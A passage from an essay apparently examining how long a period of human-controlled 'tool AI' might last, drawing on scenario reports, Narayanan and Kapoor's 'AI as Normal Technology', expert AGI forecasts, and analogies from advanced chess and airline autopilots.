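If the arrangement has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, the overall risk is about 9%. If the yearly chance of abandonment fell from 5% to 1%, the overall risk would be just under 4%. But if people did nothing useful with the ten years, the risk would be 20% however stable the arrangement was. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that instability can matter a great deal even within ten years, and that a short tool period is reassuring only if people use it to make the next stage safer.

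Another member of the group suggested using it to make tool AIs part of a safety framework around AGI, where they could monitor other AI systems. The idea was modeled on aircraft safety, where, according to this member, regulations call for backup control channels that different suppliers develop independently and that run on separate hardware.

Drexler expects superintelligent services to come before self-modifying agents but gives no dates, so the gap could be decades or months. His plan to prepare defences also depends on how people use that time.

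### A temporary arrangement until 2035

Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* introduced two scenarios for 2035, one about tool AI. In that scenario, developers focus on powerful, controllable systems that assist people and have limited agency, and these systems provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. This is closest to tool AI in the approval sense.

The institute, a nonprofit that works on emerging technologies, published the scenarios in August 2025. The tool period in them lasts about ten years, though it could continue past 2035, where the scenario stops. The institute offers both scenarios as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), includes a future in which people stay in the loop for most tasks. GO-Science also says its scenarios are not predictions.

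Thirteen people, including Aguirre and the economist Anton Korinek, were interviewed or gave feedback on the tool AI scenario. A commenter on the announcement was surprised to read that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a future with tool AI, at least in the near term. In the commenter's earlier survey of Effective Altruism Forum users, only one of 39 had voted to ban AI agents. The commenter noted that the option implied a permanent ban, and that a temporary one might have had more support.

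elteerkers (2025), who posted *Foresight Institute launches two possible future scenarios with AI*, agreed, saying that people had seen tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim", and might have reacted very differently to being locked into it forever. They liked that society could still develop AGI later, once it had got used to tool AI and set up better ways to handle what came next.

These are the preferences of a small group that the institute chose. They are still relevant to enforced stability, because a temporary limit may attract support that a permanent one would not. A temporary limit also needs some way to decide when it should end.

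Aguirre's Keep The Future Human suggests a condition that could replace a date for ending the tool period. AI could act autonomously only within limits that its developers can guarantee, by giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. If the only reason is a record of successful trials, we can estimate the wait. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million attempts, developers would need about three million trials without a failure. That would take about eight years at 1,000 trials a day, or three days at a million a day. A mathematical proof might avoid the wait. Trials would be little help with failures that are too dangerous to risk even once.

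### The case for decades of human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. In a 2025 guide to their ideas in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect AI to keep improving, but argue that its effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly.

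They divide the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as language models, and companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Individuals then learn to use the product, and finally organisations, laws and business models adapt to it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, list obstacles at every stage. Products may be too unreliable, users need time to learn, and companies have to reorganise, as factories did when they switched to electricity. A better model removes few of these obstacles. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

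This is Amdahl's law again. Gwern applies it to a slow person in a fast process and expects competitors to remove the person. Narayanan and Kapoor instead see many slow parts outside the AI, such as regulations and agreements between organisations, which no company can remove just by buying a better model.

Narayanan thinks slow adoption also slows AI development. Developers have already used most of what AI can learn from the internet, so it now has to learn by doing, which requires people to put it to work. He says self-driving cars took decades for this reason. Gwern also thinks AI learns from acting, but he treats this as a reason for companies to give AI more freedom. Narayanan thinks companies may be unable to do this quickly when mistakes are dangerous.

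Early figures support the claim that adoption is slow. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures describe chatbot use before agents became common, so they are weak evidence about how quickly people will hand work to agents.

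Narayanan predicts that most human work will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He and Kapoor think that controlling AI does not require first giving it human values and does not look especially hard. If they are right, tool AI in the bounded-task sense could last for decades, because people would keep setting the tasks. It is less clear that people would approve each action. Another post in AI as Normal Technology acknowledges mounting evidence of agents working autonomously, or nearly so, for very long periods on certain kinds of task.

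Narayanan and Kapoor also do not say what would end the period. They decline requests to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They write "We do not know" about what comes after the world they describe. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* thought Narayanan expected a gradual path from current AI to something very much like AGI over the next few decades, but worried about having misunderstood him. If that reading is right, those decades are a transition during which AI could take over more and more decisions.

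Their argument is strongest for fields like medicine, where liability, professional rules and device regulation limit what AI may do. It is weaker for AI research, where Anthropic let Claude lead much more of its work within six months. The company builds the AI, employs the people who use it, and needs nobody's permission to let it edit code, so most of the obstacles Narayanan lists are missing.

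A mistake about AI research would damage their forecast most. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it improves itself in a repeating cycle. They doubt that even this would lead to superintelligence, because they think better technical design can't overcome the outside obstacles to building and using powerful AI. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong, so any error in their estimate of "decades" is likely to be more than a few years.

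### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, and Narayanan reports a projection that the profession will grow for decades. He says the reason does not seem to be that anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI. Hinton based a conclusion about employment on a forecast about ability, and the conclusion could fail even if the forecast was roughly right.

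Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, had a similar experience with a 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the essay was eerily accurate about the technology. His predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later acknowledged. Two cases prove little, but they are a reason to be careful about treating any predicted date for AGI as the end of the tool period.

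Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He thought agents still lacked important abilities, such as learning continually from experience, and that these problems would take years to solve. His figure matches the reading-group member's, but that member was estimating how long people would use tools. Companies could use agents more and more throughout the decade before Karpathy expects AGI.

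OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a much earlier date but for a narrower ability. It said in September 2026, 18 months before that target, that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so it is a tool in the bounded-task sense. The researcher might be one too, if people still choose its projects. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast because it may be meant to motivate staff or attract investors.

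*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks a large group of computer scientists, economists and other specialists about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. In spring 2026, the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The definition was demanding, since AI would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it did, the median expert's date was 2050, and the median date among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, was 2047.

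The condition makes the date look earlier than it is. An 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if so, imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

Combining the two medians is only approximate, because different experts may be the median on each question. Still, the typical panelist seems to think AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2050 or never. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress, so AGI may well arrive earlier. Agents could also do most of the world's office work without approval long before they met such a strict definition of AGI.

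Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants AI companies to slow down, has asked for "an extra year or two", but that figure doesn't indicate how long tool AI would last without the delay. Even a delay that short could hold back a lot of progress, since METR's time horizons would grow 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two if they kept doubling every four months. But a slowdown would not prevent companies from giving their existing agents more freedom.

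| Source | Starting point | Length or date | What happens at the end | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Grace's reading group | Probably the first human-level AI | About 10 years | People move from tools to agents | Use |
| Drexler | Superintelligent services | None given | Self-modifying agents emerge | Order of events |
| Foresight Institute | 2025 | Until 2035 | The scenario stops | Imagined use |
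| GO-Science | The present | Until 2030 | The scenario stops | Imagined use |
| AI as Normal Technology | 2025 | Decades | Unknown | Use |
| Karpathy | His interview | About 10 years | AGI | Capability |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher | Capability, as a company target |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Spring 2026 | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 | AGI | Capability |
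| Amodei | 2026 | One or two extra years | Not specified | Requested delay |

Estimates of how long people will use AI as a tool range from ten years to several decades, and neither figure is based on a calculation. The forecast dates for AI capabilities are more precise, but a tool period could end before any of them if people stopped checking agents that fell well short of AGI, or after them if the law kept people in charge of AI that could work without them.

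### Chess teams and airline pilots

Chess is a rare case in which people can roughly estimate how long human judgement improved a machine's decisions. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, Kasparov played the first public match of advanced chess, in which each player used a chess program. Gwern estimates that human choices began to lose games around 2007. The partnership therefore worked for about nine years, although the change was gradual and the end date is one writer's judgement.

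It lasted that long because people and programs made different mistakes. The programs calculated far better, but for years a person could recognise when a move the program rated highly was bad in the long run. In other fields, the useful period could be much shorter. Less than two years after GPT-4's release, physicians using it in the diagnosis trial scored below GPT-4 alone.

Chess also offered almost no reason to keep people involved once they stopped helping. Every game produces a clear result, a bad move can do no worse than lose the game, and a program can play millions of practice games. Narayanan argues that most work is different. He separates tasks where people are limited by how much they can calculate, such as chess, from those with other limits. In writing, the limit is in the task itself, so even a very capable system may not be vastly better than a skilled person. In medical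 research, people are limited by missing knowledge, which even a very intelligent system would have to get from experiments. If he is right, nine years is a poor guide for most jobs, and people might keep adding something for much longer.

Airline pilots have kept their position for far longer. In June 1965, a British airliner made the first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight. More than sixty years later, American rules still require at least two pilots on an airline flight and give the captain final authority over the aircraft. Gwern doubts, though, that having a pilot oversee the autopilot makes a flight any safer.

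Regulators can enforce this rule easily because they license the aircraft, the airline and the pilots, and an airliner without a crew would be hard to hide. Aviation is therefore an example of enforced stability, but one in which airlines have only a modest reason to break the rule. If two pilots cost $600 an hour between them and the plane carries 150 passengers, removing both would save each passenger $4 an hour, and nobody would arrive any sooner. Many passengers would probably pay more than that to have a pilot on board.

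Flight automation is also less complete than it may appear. Automatic landing needs suitable equipment on the ground and in the aircraft, and pilots still deal with unexpected failures. An autopilot that could handle every part of every flight might make the rule harder to keep. Pilots supervise the autopilot much as experienced programmers supervise Claude Code. They choose a course and altitude, watch the autopilot carry out their instructions, and take over if something goes wrong, without approving each movement of the controls. The arrangement that has lasted for sixty years is human command of a machine with a limited task, which is weaker than human approval of every action.

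Automation has still reduced the number of people in command. Airliners once carried a flight engineer to manage the engines and other systems. Manufacturers automated most of that work, and regulators accepted cockpits with two pilots but kept the rules protecting the captain's authority.

Military aviation has moved faster. Gwern writes that the American armed forces had insisted they would never use fully autonomous drones, but that within a few years, by 2019, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. The armed forces had much more to gain from autonomy than an airline would, because a drone that has to wait for a pilot's decision may lose its target, while removing an airliner's pilot doesn't shorten the flight.
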